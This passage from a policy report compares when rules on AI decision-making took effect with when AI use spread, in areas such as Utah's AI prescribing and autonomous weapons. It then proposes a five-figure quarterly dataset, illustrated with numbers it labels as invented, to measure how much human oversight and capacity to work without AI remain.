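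| Prescribing without a clinician | No confirmed date; Doctronic's physicians still approved every renewal in October 2026 | Unknown | Utah's agreement itself | Older licensing laws; Utah's agreement, October 2025 | Company reports to the state; independent review under way |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Unknown | US directive, November 2012 | The same directive, which officials can waive | Unknown; no weapon was known to have been through the review by 2019 |

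In every row except federal civilian work, some enforceable rule existed before AI use became common, and usually before it began. By the dates alone, the rules look well ahead, but this depends heavily on which rules the table counts. If it counted only rules that settle who decides, the rows for courtroom filings and clinical tools would have later dates or none, because Rule 11 and device law generally don't settle that.

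The adoption column is weaker because none of the five areas has a public figure for the share of decisions that people have delegated to AI. As a result, nobody can calculate what that share was on the date of each rule. Prescribing is the one area where it was probably close to zero, because Utah signed its agreement before the service began.

The evidence is weakest on compliance. The five entries measure different things, and the hospital figure doesn't measure compliance with a law. Public data therefore give some support to the claim that rules come early, but they can't show that the rules keep people in control.

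### The numbers nobody publishes

No regularly published data show how often people override AI or which decisions an institution could still make without it. Utah has figures on how often physicians agreed with the AI in one small pilot, and Michigan reviewed its fraud findings after a scandal, but neither provides regular data for comparing institutions.

The smallest useful dataset would need only five entries for each type of decision, reported every quarter alongside the date of the rule that governs it. The figures here are invented, for a benefits agency:

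| What the agency reports | Example |
|---|---|
| Decisions made | 10,000 |
| Decisions that AI made alone, or in which staff saw its answer first | 8,000 |
| AI answers that staff changed | 240 |
| Deliberately wrong answers that staff caught in a test | 20 of 50 |
| Cases staff completed in a day without AI, compared with a normal day | 45 of 150 |

The first two entries give an upper limit of 80% on delegation. Staff changed 3% of the AI's answers and missed 60% of the planted errors, so their review isn't protecting claimants very well.

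The last entry is the closest to a direct measure of lock-in. If the agency switched the AI off, its backlog would grow by 105 cases a day. Suppose staff could handle 120 cases a day without AI a year earlier. The agency would since have lost most of its ability to return to working without AI, even if the share of decisions involving AI had not changed. A regulator who saw that trend would know to act before staff capacity fell further.

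Much of this would be easy to collect, since software can log the first three entries automatically. The two tests would take staff time, and some hospitals couldn't safely switch off a tool for a day, so they would have to use old cases. Somebody outside the institution should choose the planted errors, because managers would be tempted to pick easy ones. Agencies could publish the results in Britain's existing transparency records and the existing American inventories.

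The data would still omit decisions made with unapproved chatbots and military targeting decisions. Covering the first would require a confidential survey that asks employees whether they consulted AI before their last decision and whether they had made up their minds before consulting it. Armed forces won't publish how often officers reject a recommended target. But the Pentagon already has to report to Congress every year on the autonomous weapons it approves, and Congress could require it to include the same five numbers for targeting software in a classified annex.
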